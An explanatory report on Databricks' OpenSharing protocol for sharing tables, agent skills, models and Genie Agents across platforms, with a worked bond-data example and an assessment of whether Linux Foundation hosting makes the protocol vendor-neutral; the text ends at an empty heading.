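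| Prospectuses | Downloaded PDFs and a search index | Often until the bond matures |
| Yield model | The weights and code, perhaps in a running service | Until the market has changed enough to make the estimates poor |
| Skill for the price table | A saved folder or the text in an agent's records | As long as the bank has price data to use it on |

The company's strongest leverage over the bank is therefore its ability to withhold future prices. A customer that stops paying for the table soon has outdated data, while one that stops paying for a model could keep using it for months. Revoking access also doesn't affect what the bank has already made from the assets. If the bank trained its own model on the prospectuses, deleting every PDF wouldn't change that model. The company can only rely on its contract, which might require the bank to delete its copies.

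The company may not mind if others copy the "bond-prices" skill. The skill explains how to use a product that the bank has to buy separately, so the company gains if the instructions spread. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, an essay from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), argues that people already share skills on the open-source model, which allows others to copy and change what they receive. The company would have more reason to mind if the skill contained its private method for valuing bonds that rarely trade, because the bank could learn the method by reading the instructions once.

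The company can also cut off access by accident. If it deletes the schema or catalog that contains a skill, Databricks deletes the skill too, even if the skill is in an active share. The company then can't add another asset with the same name to that share. Agents that read the skill live would lose it without warning, while a bank with a saved copy could keep using it.

### Sharing a Genie Agent

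Databricks' product also lets providers share a Genie Agent, a program that answers ordinary-language questions about a set of tables. The company could set one up with its price table, instructions about the two price columns and some sample queries. A bank analyst would type "Which of our bonds fell most last week?" and get an answer without writing a query.

Han and colleagues announced four optional controls in their launch post. A provider can hide its instructions from the recipient, allow access to the data only through the agent, set a daily limit on prompts and cap the number of rows a recipient can export. They suggest providers could then charge by usage instead of selling a licence for the full data.

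These controls are possible because Databricks runs the agent. An ordinary skill can't hide its instructions from the bank, since the bank's own agent has to read them. With a Genie Agent, Databricks' software can read the instructions and show the bank only the answer. This resembles the trusted query engines that Puttaswamy and colleagues use for filtered tables.

The controls are also optional, and sharing a Genie Agent without them gives the recipient a lot. Databricks' *Share a Genie Agent using OpenSharing* describes a share that contains all of the agent's tables, instructions, sample queries and SQL functions. The recipient mounts the share and gets a local agent that includes them all. In September 2026 the feature was in beta, and the guide did not explain how to turn on any of the four controls.

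They also describe sharing that is less live than the rest of OpenSharing, because Databricks takes a snapshot of the agent when the company clicks "Share". If the company later corrects an instruction, the shared agent doesn't change, and a customer who joins afterwards gets the old snapshot too. The tables probably remain live, since recipients lose access to the data if the person who shared the agent loses permission to read it. So the bank could get current prices but outdated instructions. The agent's configuration must be smaller than 256 KB when compressed, which is ample for text.

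How well a limit protects the data depends on how low it is. The price table has about 1.8 million rows for the year. If the company allows 50 prompts a day and 1,000 exported rows per prompt, the bank could export 50,000 rows a day and have the whole year's prices in 37 days. With 20 prompts a day and 100 rows per prompt, it could export 2,000 rows a day and would never catch up, because the company adds 5,000 every evening. Hidden instructions can also leak gradually, since an analyst who compares enough answers with known prices can work out which column the agent uses.

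### Handing something over or offering its use

A shared skill or model is an artefact that the recipient holds and runs itself. A Genie Agent with all the controls on is closer to a service, because the bank gets answers but can't access the instructions or most of the data. If the company revokes access, the bank keeps only the answers it has received and the rows it has exported.

The company could also offer its yield model as a service, running it on its own machines. The bank would send the details of a bond and receive an estimate. The company could charge for each estimate, and every customer would get version 2 on the day it came out. When the company shares the model through OpenSharing instead, the bank runs it itself, so OpenSharing provides neither a way to charge per estimate nor same-day updates for every customer.

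A customer may be able to copy a model even if it is offered only as a service. The bank could recover the entire tiny yield model with three questions. For a AAA bond with no time left, the model gives 2.0, which is the first weight. For a AAA bond with one year left, it gives 2.1, so the weight for maturity is 0.1. For an AA bond with no time left, it gives 2.4, so the weight for the rating is 0.4. A model with billions of weights is far harder to reconstruct, but a customer can still collect thousands of its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them.

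Recipients often have good reasons to want the artefact. To get estimates from the company's service, the bank would have to reveal which bonds it is interested in, and it may not want outsiders to know if it is about to sell a large holding. If it runs the model itself, its questions stay on its own machines or with its own cloud supplier. It can also test the model before relying on it, keep the version it has approved and keep using it when the company's service is down.

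## Which recipients can receive which assets

The bank can hold the skill and the model itself only if both can reach the platform the bank uses. In its press release, Databricks (2026) promised one open protocol for skills and models that "any partner can consume", "regardless of platform". The Linux Foundation promised the same for recipients on any cloud or platform.

The promise largely holds if "platform" means the cloud supplier. Databricks lets a provider on Amazon's cloud share with a recipient on Microsoft's or Google's, and they can share skills and models if both use Databricks. But a bank that keeps its data in Snowflake would take "platform" to mean Snowflake, and in that sense the promise held only for tables and views in December 2026.

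### Three routes

On the Databricks-to-Databricks route, both sides have a workspace with Unity Catalog. The recipient sends the provider the identifier for its metastore, and the two Databricks systems then connect without a token. The Databricks-to-Open route lets a Databricks provider share with a recipient on any other platform. The recipient signs in with a credential file or through its own login system. The third route, a self-hosted server, needs no Databricks software at either end.

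| Asset | Databricks-to-Databricks | Databricks-to-Open | Self-hosted server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iceberg table | Yes | Yes | Depends on the server (MinIO's can) |
| View | Yes | Yes, from a temporary copy | The specification allows it |
| Streaming table (one that grows as data arrives) | Yes | Current version only | Not defined separately |
| Metric view (shared definitions of business figures) | Yes | No | Not defined |
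| Volume | Yes | No | Not defined |
| AI model | Yes | No | Not defined |
| Agent skill | Yes | No | Not defined |
| Notebook or Python function | Yes | No | Not defined |

The middle columns come mainly from the provider guide that Databricks had online in early December. The company's overview is less clear about views. Databricks lists them there among the extras for recipients on Databricks, but also explains who pays when a recipient with an open connector reads a view. That explanation fits the provider guide, so open recipients can evidently get views.

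Databricks labelled skill sharing a beta feature in its overview in late November, but the December guide lists it as generally available. Some accounts must still switch it on, and it requires a preview of Databricks' AI gateway that is in beta. Databricks continues to exclude open recipients, stating that they "can't access shared agent skills."

As a result, two customers can receive different assets from one share. Suppose the company shares its whole "daily" schema with two banks, one on Databricks and one on Snowflake. The Databricks bank gets the price table and the "bond-prices" skill, but the Snowflake bank gets only the table, so its agents have no instructions on which price column to use. The company would have to send the skill some other way, such as by email, and resend it after every change.

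The second bank could open a single Databricks workspace just to receive the skill, without moving any of its own data there. It could then copy the skill's folder to wherever its agents run. But the bank would have to become a Databricks customer to get a few pages of text, and its copy would go out of date like any other copy.

Even for tables, the recipient may need to update its software or change a setting. The price table has about 1.8 million rows, but the Power BI connector loads at most 1 million unless the analyst raises the limit. If the table uses deletion vectors, the bank needs version 3.1 or later of the Spark connector, or 1.1.0 or later of the Python connector.

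### Does the open code go further?

Public material suggests that the open protocol did not support skills and models before Databricks' own service offered them to outside recipients. Two months before the launch, the Delta Sharing specification still covered only tables and views. In July 2026, the description of the Delta Sharing code still presented a protocol for exchanging large datasets. In August, the project page on the Delta Lake site showed three ways to connect, all of which load tables: pandas (a Python library for data analysis), Spark and Power BI.

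These pages use the old name, and the new project has its own place on GitHub, so a draft there could define more than they do. But in late November Databricks still described the open-source project as a way to share Delta tables, even though it would have good reason to advertise a wider protocol.

An organisation that runs its own server can change the code. The financial data company could add a request that returns a skill as a zip file, but the bank's connector couldn't make that request, so the two sides would have to agree on it and write the client together. According to the press release, OpenSharing would replace custom integrations like this one.

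### How an Iceberg client opens a shared table

Support for Iceberg clients lets more recipients read shared tables. An Iceberg client normally uses a catalog to find a table's current metadata file, because each change to the table produces a new one. Databricks explains that before catalogs had a common interface, users had to keep track of that file by hand if their engine couldn't connect to a particular catalog. The Iceberg REST Catalog defines the same set of web requests for all catalogs. For OpenSharing, Databricks' sharing server responds to those requests as if the share were an Iceberg catalog.

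The company's price table is in Delta format, so the company first switches on Iceberg compatibility for it. Databricks then writes Iceberg metadata next to the Delta log. Both sets of records point to the same Parquet files, so the prices themselves aren't duplicated. The credential file now has a second address, "icebergEndpoint". The bank's client uses it with the bearer token to list the schemas (which Iceberg calls namespaces) and the tables. Then it asks for the table it wants:

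```
GET <icebergEndpoint>/v1/shares/bond_data/namespaces/daily/tables/closing_prices

{
  "metadata-location": "<the current Iceberg metadata file>",
  "metadata": { ... },
  "config": {
    "s3.access-key-id": "<temporary key>",
    "s3.secret-access-key": "<secret string>",
    "s3.session-token": "<secret string>",
    "expires-at-ms": "<expiry time>"
  }
}
```

The client follows the metadata to the lists of data files, picks out the seven files for the week and reads them with the temporary key. As with directory access, the client does the filtering.

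In Snowflake, an administrator at the bank enters the address, the token and the share's name in one command, which creates a "catalog integration". A second command uses it to create a database that shows all the share's schemas and tables. Databricks has a web page that writes these commands once someone uploads the credential file. Banks that don't want a long-lived token can use their own login system instead, as Databricks describes in *Read OpenSharing shares from an Iceberg client using Open ID Connect*.

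In *Announcing first-class support of Iceberg format in Databricks Delta Sharing*, Chang, Wu and Gaur contrast Iceberg sharing with exporting the data, converting it, uploading it to the partner's storage and running a job to keep it in sync. The comparison fits a partner whose tools have no Delta Sharing connector, but the gain is much smaller for a bank that uses Spark, which already had one. Chang and colleagues were announcing a public preview under the old name, Delta Sharing, so Databricks' customers could try Iceberg sharing before OpenSharing launched.

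Two delays can keep a Snowflake user from seeing the latest data, although it is described as "always live". Databricks writes the Iceberg metadata separately from the change to the table, so the metadata can lag behind. Snowflake also doesn't pick up new metadata automatically, so the bank has to refresh it by hand or set an interval. Databricks' example uses 30 seconds, so a corrected bond price would reach the analysts within about half a minute of the new metadata. If nobody set an interval, they could go on seeing the wrong price until someone refreshed the table.

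Snowflake shows only the tables for which the company has switched on Iceberg compatibility, so a share can appear to be missing tables. Snowflake also can't use the Iceberg route to read shared tables stored in Cloudflare R2. If the company had moved its table to R2 to avoid egress fees, it would need a copy elsewhere for its Snowflake customers, who are among the main intended users of that route.

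The route can also be used to share views, which Chang and colleagues say the Iceberg interface doesn't natively support for fine-grained access control. With a view, the company could share only its government bond data with the bank, and the data would appear in Snowflake as an ordinary Iceberg table.

Navitaire, an airline software company owned by Amadeus, shares data this way, offering airlines views of traveller data that they can read from platforms such as Snowflake. Chang and colleagues write that this avoids redundant copies. Navitaire no longer has to maintain a separate copy for each airline. But according to Databricks, when a view is shared with an Iceberg client, the provider's side computes and stores the result, so the airlines are reading a temporary copy instead of the source.

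Iceberg clients also help when the provider's tables are outside Databricks. If the company had an Iceberg table in the catalog of AWS Glue, an Amazon service, it could register the table in Unity Catalog and share it from there. According to the provider guide, a bank with an ordinary Delta Sharing connector would get a materialised copy, but the company can share the same table with an Iceberg client without materialising it. The company should also schedule regular refreshes, because Databricks may otherwise share an old version.

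Chang and colleagues argue that sharing such a table through Databricks, instead of directly from Glue or Snowflake, gives the provider one place to control and audit all its sharing, plus features such as views. This is a reasonable argument for a company that already uses Databricks. Sharing this way also makes Databricks the gateway to data held in its competitors' catalogs.

### How a storage system runs a sharing server

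Storage suppliers with a built-in sharing server bring in data from outside Databricks more directly. MinIO's documentation shows how this works in its AIStor product. Suppose the company keeps the price table in its own data centre, in a storage area ("bucket") named "prices". An administrator creates the share and then a token for the bank:

```
mc table share create myaistor/bond_data daily \
  "closing_prices:delta:prices:closing_prices/"

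mc table share token create myaistor/bond_data --expires 90d
```

The text in quotation marks gives the table's name, format, bucket and folder. The second command produces the same kind of credential file a Databricks provider would send, except that its address is that of the storage system. The bank's connector works without changes. It requests the table from AIStor, receives pre-signed URLs and downloads the files from AIStor too, so one system serves as both the sharing server and the cloud storage.

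Before creating the token, the administrator has to set the address that outside clients will use. MinIO puts this address in the credential file and in every pre-signed URL. Without this setting, AIStor uses an address it detects itself, which may work only inside the company's network. In that case, the bank couldn't connect even with a valid token. Even when the data stays on the premises, a cloud platform must be able to reach the storage system through the company's firewall.

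AIStor can also share Iceberg tables with clients that have only a Delta Sharing connector. MinIO's *Table Sharing* explains that when a request arrives, AIStor reads the table's Iceberg metadata and translates it into Delta Sharing responses, without converting the table or writing any Delta records. Databricks works in the opposite direction, writing Iceberg metadata so that Iceberg clients can read a Delta table.

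An administrator can also break a share by accident. Storage systems often delete old files automatically and have no way to check whether a file belongs to a table. If the company's system deleted every file more than 300 days old, it would remove about the first two months of the price table. The table's log would still list those files, so queries for those dates would fail. MinIO advises providers to exclude shared tables from automatic deletion. It also doesn't support using its own replication features on shared data, which rules out one easy way to place a replica near distant recipients.

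MinIO's sharing service was the only partner service generally available in June. It gave cloud platforms access to on-premises tables but not to skills or models. The earliest version that supports it dates from February 2026, four months before OpenSharing launched, and MinIO calls it an implementation of the Delta Sharing protocol, OpenSharing's old name.

The two Databricks announcements of 10 June disagreed about the other partners, and the disagreement went beyond the three suppliers said to offer a service "today":

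| Supplier | Press release | Launch post |
|---|---|---|
| MinIO | Managed service "today" | Generally available |
| Everpure | Managed service "today" | Private preview |
| Qumulo | Managed service "today" | Private preview "soon" |
| VAST Data | Coming soon | Private preview "soon" |
| Cohesity, Commvault, NetApp, Nutanix | Coming soon | By the end of 2026 |
| HPE, Rubrik | Coming soon | Not listed |

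Databricks doesn't seem to have published a newer list by early December, when only weeks remained for the four suppliers promised by the end of the year. A company that stores its data with Everpure or Qumulo should check with the supplier before planning around the service.

Besides storage companies, other data platforms can be providers. Oracle's *DeltaShare REST Endpoints* lists requests for creating shares and recipients in Oracle's AI Data Platform, and Databricks has a connector for exchanging data with SAP's Business Data Cloud. Sharing tables therefore no longer requires Databricks as either the provider or the recipient.

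### How much sharing crosses platforms

In the launch post, Databricks reported over 28,000 recipients and said 33% of shares crossed platforms. These figures cover Delta Sharing, the older protocol, up to that point and don't measure adoption of OpenSharing.

The first figure may also overstate the number of organisations. In Databricks' software, a recipient is a record that the provider creates, and a provider with two metastores needs two records for the same customer. Databricks also advises providers to create a recipient record for themselves as a test. If the 28,000 are these records, a bank that buys data from ten companies is counted at least ten times.

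The 33% can't include a skill or a model sent to another platform, because the open connectors carry only tables and views. For tables, it may understate the use of outside tools. Puttaswamy and colleagues found that about 44% of access was between two Databricks users, which leaves about 56% for all other access. The two figures measure different things at different times, but they would be consistent if recipients on other platforms queried their shares more often than those on Databricks.

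Chang and colleagues also report that usage grew by more than 300% a year for two years running. Taken literally, that means usage grew at least sixteenfold. They don't give a starting level or define usage, so the number is hard to interpret.

Procore's case is good evidence that open table sharing works for ordinary businesses, some of which may never have used Databricks. Procore, which makes construction management software, sends its customers data about their own projects. According to *How Procore is powering construction analytics with OpenSharing* (October 2026), a success story published by Procore's supplier, Databricks, the company shares hundreds of tables, and customers who could once refresh their data only daily can now do so hourly. Procore tells its customers that the service is based on the Delta Sharing protocol and connects to Power BI, Tableau and their own data warehouses.

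Adopters don't always share data across platforms. Han and colleagues list S&P Global, the financial data and ratings company, as an adopter, but in 2025 it told its market data customers that it used the Databricks-to-Databricks route, which required them to use Databricks too. A bank on Snowflake would have had to get the data another way.

### Has a skill or model crossed between platforms?

None of these cases involves a skill or a model, and supporters didn't describe exchanging either one in their launch statements. Atlassian, for example, wrote about customers getting data from its data lake, and Stripe wrote about billing and transaction data. OpenAI's head of enterprise product was "excited to collaborate" on a standard way to find and authorise access to AI assets, which is a plan rather than a current use. As of early December 2026, there was apparently no public account of anyone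 using OpenSharing to send a skill or a model from one supplier's platform to another's.

The company could get a skill to the bank on Snowflake today by treating it as data. A skill consists mostly of text files, and a table can hold text:

| path | content |
|---|---|
| SKILL.md | The name, description and instructions |
| scripts/accrued_interest.py | The code for accrued interest |
| references/column_guide.md | The guide to the columns |

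The company would add this small table to the share, and the bank would read it through the Iceberg interface or an open connector. A short script at the bank would write each row to a file and rebuild the folder. When the company changed an instruction, the script would update the bank's copy the next time it ran. The company could withdraw access to the table, as it can for prices.

This would be a poor way to send a 16 GB model. It also loses some of what Databricks offers for skills, since the bank's agents couldn't find the skill in a catalog by its description until the script had run. The company and the bank would have to agree on what the columns mean, and the bank would need a second script if another data provider chose different columns.

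## What hosting by the Linux Foundation changes

The company and the bank could agree by email on what the columns in their skill table mean, but a standard has to define such columns for everyone, so it matters who decides. Databricks wrote in its press release that hosting by the Linux Foundation makes OpenSharing "a vendor-neutral open source project".

"Vendor-neutral" can mean that no single company owns the project's name, that no single company decides what changes, that anyone may implement the published text, or that nobody can withdraw the licence for released code. Hosting by itself normally ensures only the first.

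### The text, the licence, the name and the decisions

Outsiders could implement the table-sharing protocol long before June 2026 because Databricks had published its specification. *Open source self-hosted Delta Sharing server* (Okawa, 2023) introduced a small sharing server written in Rust, and MinIO and Oracle have built the protocol into their products. A developer who wants to write a server for agent skills also needs a specification, which the move to the Linux Foundation doesn't itself provide.

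The Delta Sharing code was under the Apache 2.0 licence in December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and can't be revoked for code already released. If Databricks abandoned the project, the financial data company could keep running its self-hosted server and pay someone to maintain it. It would have this right even if the project had never joined a foundation.

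Later versions are less certain to stay open source. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that suppliers had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. A supplier can do this only if it controls the project's governance and has the necessary legal rights, for example because contributors signed over their copyright.

Hosting makes such a change harder. According to the Linux Foundation's *Community Project*, a page archived in 2021, contributors keep ownership of their code and license it to the project. So if Databricks' employees wrote most of the code, Databricks still owns most of it and could build a closed successor. But it would have trouble releasing that successor under the project's name, because the Foundation, according to the same page, is the neutral owner of each project's trademarks, web domains and online accounts.

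The owner of the OpenSharing trademark can decide which products may use the name. The launch announcements don't state who owns the trademark. If the Linux Foundation does, as is usual for its projects, Databricks can't deny competitors use of the name. Databricks already sells "Databricks OpenSharing", and the Foundation would have to consider a request for "Snowflake OpenSharing" on the same terms.

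Hosting protects least against one company making the decisions. The Delta Sharing specification is a file in the same GitHub repository as the code, so the people who approve changes there can change the protocol. The Linux Foundation's *Project governance* describes a governing board and a separate technical committee. Companies pay dues to join the board, which decides strategy and spending. Individuals join the committee by contributing, and it decides technical policy.

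If the bank wanted the protocol to keep old versions of every skill, one of its engineers would have to propose the change and persuade the committee, and most of the committee might work for Databricks. Paying membership dues wouldn't entitle the bank to the change.

### What changed in June 2026

Delta Sharing had been at the Linux Foundation since 2021 as part of Delta Lake. Databricks' *Delta Lake Now Hosted by the Linux Foundation* (2019) called the Foundation a "neutral home" with an open-governance model. The LF AI & Data Foundation is a group of AI and data projects within the Linux Foundation. According to its *Delta Lake Home*, Databricks contributed Delta Lake to the group in May 2024. Databricks is a premier member of the group and has a seat on its board.

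The claim of neutrality is also older than OpenSharing. Delta Lake's Delta Sharing page, *An open standard for secure data sharing*, described Delta Lake as "not controlled by any single company".

The June move therefore split the protocol from Delta Lake rather than transferring it from Databricks to the Foundation. Han and colleagues describe the result as "an independent open-source project". A separate project can have its own committee, so the people who maintain a table format no longer have to decide how agent skills should work. But one company can dominate a small project more easily than a large one.

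An outsider would need two documents to find out who controls OpenSharing: the charter, which sets the voting rules, and a list of the steering committee members and maintainers (the people who can approve changes) with their employers. Neither press release includes any of this or names the licence. In the Linux Foundation's release, its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, said the move could foster "shared governance". A company can check GitHub and the project's website for these documents before it commits engineers.

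### From a neutral host to shared control

The argument that hosting leads to shared control has four steps:

1. Companies hesitate to build on a technology that a competitor controls.
2. A foundation takes some of that control away from the competitor.
3. Other companies then assign engineers to the project.
4. Those engineers earn seats on the technical committee, and no single company can decide alone.

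Economists call the worry behind this argument "hold-up". Suppose a storage supplier spends a year building a sharing server. If Databricks alone controlled the protocol, it could then change the requests to suit its own product, and the supplier would have to rebuild its server or lose its connection to Databricks' customers. A supplier that expects this may not build the server at all.

In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) tested the argument on PyTorch, the neural-network library that Meta handed to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. PyTorch had been open source for years, so the move changed who controlled it but not who could use it. Meta announced the move without warning, so other companies are less likely to have adjusted their plans beforehand.

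The researchers collected the contributions of 4,138 people between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified 964 who worked for 72 important outside firms, including NVIDIA, Apple and Microsoft, and compared how participation changed across groups after the move. As a further check, they used contributors to TensorFlow, a similar library that Google controls.

Participation by outside firms rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's participation rose at first and then dropped sharply, so the total number of contributors increased only slightly. The increase among outside firms came from chip manufacturers, which had the most to fear from Meta because they have to keep their chips working with PyTorch. Cloud providers and application developers, which mainly use the library, didn't change their participation. Nagle's laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation and GitHub,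 but neither had a role in the analysis.

This is good evidence for the first three steps, at least for companies whose products depend on compatibility. The storage suppliers are in that position with OpenSharing. Banks and data companies are more like the application developers, so the PyTorch results give little reason to expect them to send engineers.

The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Over the whole period, the 72 outside firms made about 7% of the commits, or recorded changes to the code, while Meta made over 70%. Even if the outside firms' share had started at 7% and grown by a quarter, it would have reached only about 9%. The Foundation gives technical seats to people who contribute, although commits aren't votes.

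*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) reviews studies in which foundations limited one company's dominance and attracted new contributors, especially volunteers who didn't want to work for a company for free. But it also cites OpenStack, a large cloud-software project where about 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits.

Foster studied three projects whose suppliers changed the licence. In each case, developers continued the last open version as a new project, known as a fork. The forks had contributors from a wider range of organisations than the originals, especially when a neutral foundation hosted them.

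All three forks began after a supplier restricted a licence, which gave outsiders a strong reason to take over the work. New contributors created two of them. The third, Valkey, started with people who had already contributed to Redis, the original project, while employed elsewhere. When a company donates its own project, outsiders don't have the same reason to step in, and the project doesn't automatically come with experienced outside contributors like Valkey's.

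### Delta Lake's record

Delta Lake is a closer comparison, because it has the same donor and host as OpenSharing and included Delta Sharing for five years. In the Linux Foundation's 2019 announcement, Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said the company wanted Delta Lake to be "open source in the truest form".

Almost three years later, Merced (2022), in *Table Format Governance and Community Contributions*, used GitHub data to estimate where contributors to three open table formats worked. Databricks accounted for 81.3% of contributions to Delta Lake. The largest company share was 18.7% for Apache Iceberg (Netflix) and 21.6% for Apache Hudi (Uber).

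Merced also couldn't find a public list of the members of Delta Lake's steering committee. An earlier version of the contribution guide named people who may have been members, all Databricks employees, but someone had removed the names. Iceberg and Hudi belong to the Apache Software Foundation, which requires a project to attract committers from different organisations before it leaves incubation. The Linux Foundation had no such requirement.

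Merced worked for Dremio, a Databricks competitor that supported Iceberg, and had a reason to stress these differences. Still, the gap is too large for missing data to explain, since contributors with no known employer made up only 10.6% of the Delta Lake total. Dremio has since become part of SAP, which supported the launch of OpenSharing.

Databricks' customers also had Delta Lake features that the open version lacked. Several competitors had questioned whether Delta Lake was really open source, according to Curry's *Databricks Contributes To Three Open Source Projects* (2022). In the summer of 2022, Databricks promised to contribute all its Delta Lake features to the Foundation, as Computer Weekly reported in *Databricks hoists mainsail on flagship open source projects*.

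Hosting didn't require Databricks to release those features in 2019, and the company chose when to release them. The same could happen with agent skills, which Databricks already lets its own customers share.

Participation in Delta Lake grew. Zemlin reported in the Linux Foundation's *Delta Lake project announces the availability of 2.0 Release Candidate* that the number of contributors had risen 60% in a year, and named Uber, Walmart and CloudBees among the organisations involved. The Linux Foundation's *Delta Lake Project* listed 4,139 contributors from 612 organisations in May 2025. The project's website gives a much lower total, more than 190 developers from over 70 organisations. The two sources must count differently, and neither total shows who makes the project's decisions.

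The website's list of maintainers is more useful. It is undated, but it appears beside a reference to a conference in Bilbao that took place in 2023, so it may be several years old. These are Delta Lake's figures for three parts of the project, with the maintainers counted from that list:

| Part of Delta Lake | Contributors | Organisations | Maintainers employed by Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
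| Main Delta code | 192 | 43 | 7 of 15 |
| Delta Rust | 50 | 26 | 1 of 10 |
| Delta Sharing | 19 | 2 | 3 of 4 |

The Linux Foundation hosted all three parts, but they differed greatly in how control was distributed. Delta Rust, a connector for programs written in Rust and Python, had maintainers from Scribd, Microsoft, BASF and other companies. Thousands of organisations used Delta Sharing, but its contributors came from only two. Hosting allowed outsiders to take over much of the work on Delta Rust, but it didn't attract many to Delta Sharing.

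If OpenSharing started with the same maintainers, Databricks could still decide most changes. Others may have joined since, so a current list of maintainers would be better evidence of who decides than the number of users.

### Who supported the launch

The two press releases contain statements from ten companies besides the donor and the host:

| Company | Business | Connection to Databricks |
|---|---|---|
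| Acxiom | Marketing data | None stated |
| Amadeus | Travel technology | Works with Databricks and uses SecureConnect |
| Atlassian | Workplace software | Uses OpenSharing "from Databricks" to share data with customers |
| Cotality | Property data | None stated |
| Kythera Labs | Healthcare data | None stated |
| LSEG (London Stock Exchange Group) | Financial data | Has joint customers and is helping Databricks "shape this offering" |
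| MinIO | Data storage | Storage partner |
| OpenAI | AI models | Collaborates on access to AI assets |
| SAP | Business software | Partner whose data platform connects to Databricks |
| Stripe | Payments | Partner |

At least seven of the ten have a working or commercial relationship with Databricks, which is normal for a launch and doesn't make their support insincere. Most of them want to deliver data to customers, so their statements are evidence of demand for the protocol, but none of them mentions assigning engineers to the project or joining a committee. LSEG comes closest to describing a role in the protocol's design, but it is helping Databricks, not the Foundation.

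Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Snowflake provided no statements and aren't among the storage partners. They have some reason to hold back, because OpenSharing, as heise online describes it, is an open alternative to the proprietary data marketplaces of the largest cloud providers.

Their absence doesn't show that they oppose the protocol. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published an article about using Delta Sharing with its storage service. Microsoft sells Databricks on its cloud, and its Power BI software can read shared tables, as can Snowflake.

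Snowflake can read tables with little work because it already has an Iceberg interface. To receive skills directly, it would have to build something new around a protocol that its competitor, Databricks, invented. Fear of hold-up discourages this kind of investment. A Snowflake engineer among OpenSharing's maintainers would therefore be much better evidence of neutrality than another statement from a Databricks partner.

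### Why Databricks gave the protocol away

Akram Chetibi, the Databricks product director, told TechTarget that customers and partners don't want to be confined to one supplier's system when they collaborate. A proprietary approach "simply doesn't stick because it constrains innovation", Chetibi said. Ghodsi gave a more competitive reason in 2019, when he predicted that the Foundation's community would help Delta Lake quickly become the standard for storing data in data lakes.

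Both reasons fit a wider pattern in Osborne's study of 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, which drew on companies' proposals and blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies gave up sole control partly for benefits such as outside contributors, lower development costs and influence over industry standards. Commercial strategy wasn't the only motive, because individual developers often championed the donations inside their companies.

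Databricks also has a direct commercial interest in an open protocol. Suppose the financial data company has 100 customers and 40 of them use Databricks. A proprietary sharing feature would reach only those 40, while an open protocol can deliver the price table to all 100. This makes Databricks more useful to the data company, which may then pay for SecureConnect or for the computing behind filtered views.

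But Databricks also benefits if some assets work only between its own customers, because the other 60 then have a reason to sign up. It therefore has a clearer interest in a widely used protocol for tables than in making skills as easy to receive on Snowflake as on Databricks.

The two analysts in TechTarget's article didn't discuss this conflict. William McKnight of McKnight Consulting argued that organisations with many data formats need a vendor-neutral standard. Stephen Catanzano of Omdia, which has the same owner as TechTarget, called OpenSharing "a solid development". Osborne cites a more sceptical scholar, Nick Srnicek, who argues that free AI software obscures a battle between the major companies.

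A supplier may also have less reason to stay open once its product succeeds. Foster quotes the researcher Dirk Riehle, who argues that suppliers of mature products need the goodwill of open source less and face more pressure to increase profits. Databricks needs other companies to adopt OpenSharing now, but it would need them less if the protocol became the standard.

However, Foster cites an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found no evidence that restrictive licences had improved suppliers' financial results. Elastic restricted the licence of its search software in 2021, then added an open-source licence again in 2024.

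## The argument for a common standard, and the standards that already exist

The Linux Foundation argued in its launch release for OpenSharing that companies using AI agents had no standard way to exchange AI assets, so they had to build "point-to-point integrations" or rely on proprietary marketplaces. Databricks made the same argument and called the custom integrations expensive. Neither gave a cost or said how many such integrations exist.

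The argument has four premises:

1. Pairs of organisations now build a separate integration for each exchange.
2. One protocol can describe all the assets they want to exchange.
3. Implementing that protocol costs less than building the integrations.
4. Enough providers and recipients will adopt it.

### 600 links or 50 implementations

Suppose 30 banks each buy data from the same 20 suppliers. If each pair builds its own link, they need 20 × 30 = 600 links. With a common protocol, each organisation implements it once, for a total of 20 + 30 = 50 implementations. The difference grows as more organisations join, because a 31st bank would add only one implementation with the protocol, compared with 20 links without it.

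The number of links actually needed is probably much lower than 600. If each bank buys from only four suppliers, the 30 banks need 120 links. An implementation may also cost more than a link, since it has to work with partners its developers have never met. If it costs three times as much, 50 implementations cost the same as 150 links, so building the 120 links would be cheaper. If every bank bought from all 20 suppliers, the protocol would save money as long as an implementation cost less than 12 times as much as a link.

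However, few suppliers or banks would have to write their own implementation. The financial data company can use the sharing server built into Databricks or MinIO, and the bank can install an existing connector. The developer of each implementation then spreads its cost over all its customers. This is a good answer to the objection about cost, at least for tables, where servers and connectors already exist.

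But it also weakens the first premise, because companies on the same platform don't need a link. If the 50 organisations used five platforms, the makers of those platforms would need at most ten two-way bridges, compared with five implementations of a common protocol. The protocol would then at most halve the work, compared with a reduction by a factor of 12 in the original calculation.

It is also unclear how many companies build custom integrations for skills. The financial data company could put "bond-prices" in a private GitHub repository and let the bank's engineers read it. GitHub already keeps old versions and controls access. The bank would have to download each update and connect the folder to its agents, and the company would have to manage access to the repository separately from access to the price table. That would be a nuisance for a company with hundreds of customers, but not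 an expensive engineering project.

### One protocol or one for each asset

The company in the example has a table, a model and a skill to share. If each pair of organisations built a separate link for each of these three kinds of asset, the 600 links would become 1,800. The organisations would need 150 implementations with a separate standard for each kind, or 50 with one protocol for everything.

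So three separate standards would save 1,650 of the 1,750 pieces of work that a single protocol could save. The case for OpenSharing, rather than for standards in general, rests on the other 100. Even that figure overstates the saving, because an implementation that handles three kinds of asset takes more work than one that handles only tables.

A single protocol can serve assets that have little in common because it doesn't have to handle how each one is used. A table needs a query engine, a model needs particular software and hardware, and a skill needs an agent. For all of them, the protocol can identify the asset, check the recipient's permission and give access to a folder, while other standards define what the folder contains. William McKnight, one of the two analysts in TechTarget's article, liked this aspect of OpenSharing and described it as treating data, model weights and code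 as "a single, governed package".

A single protocol would let the bank use one login for everything and let the company withdraw access in one place. It could also help keep related assets consistent with each other. Suppose the company renames the column "full_price", which the skill tells agents to use for valuing a holding. If the table and the skill reach the bank through different systems, the bank's agents may have the new table and the old instructions for days. With both in one live share, the mismatch could last only as long as the company takes to make the two changes. OpenSharing doesn't eliminate the mismatch completely, because updating a table and updating a skill are still separate operations.

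### A common format for the skill

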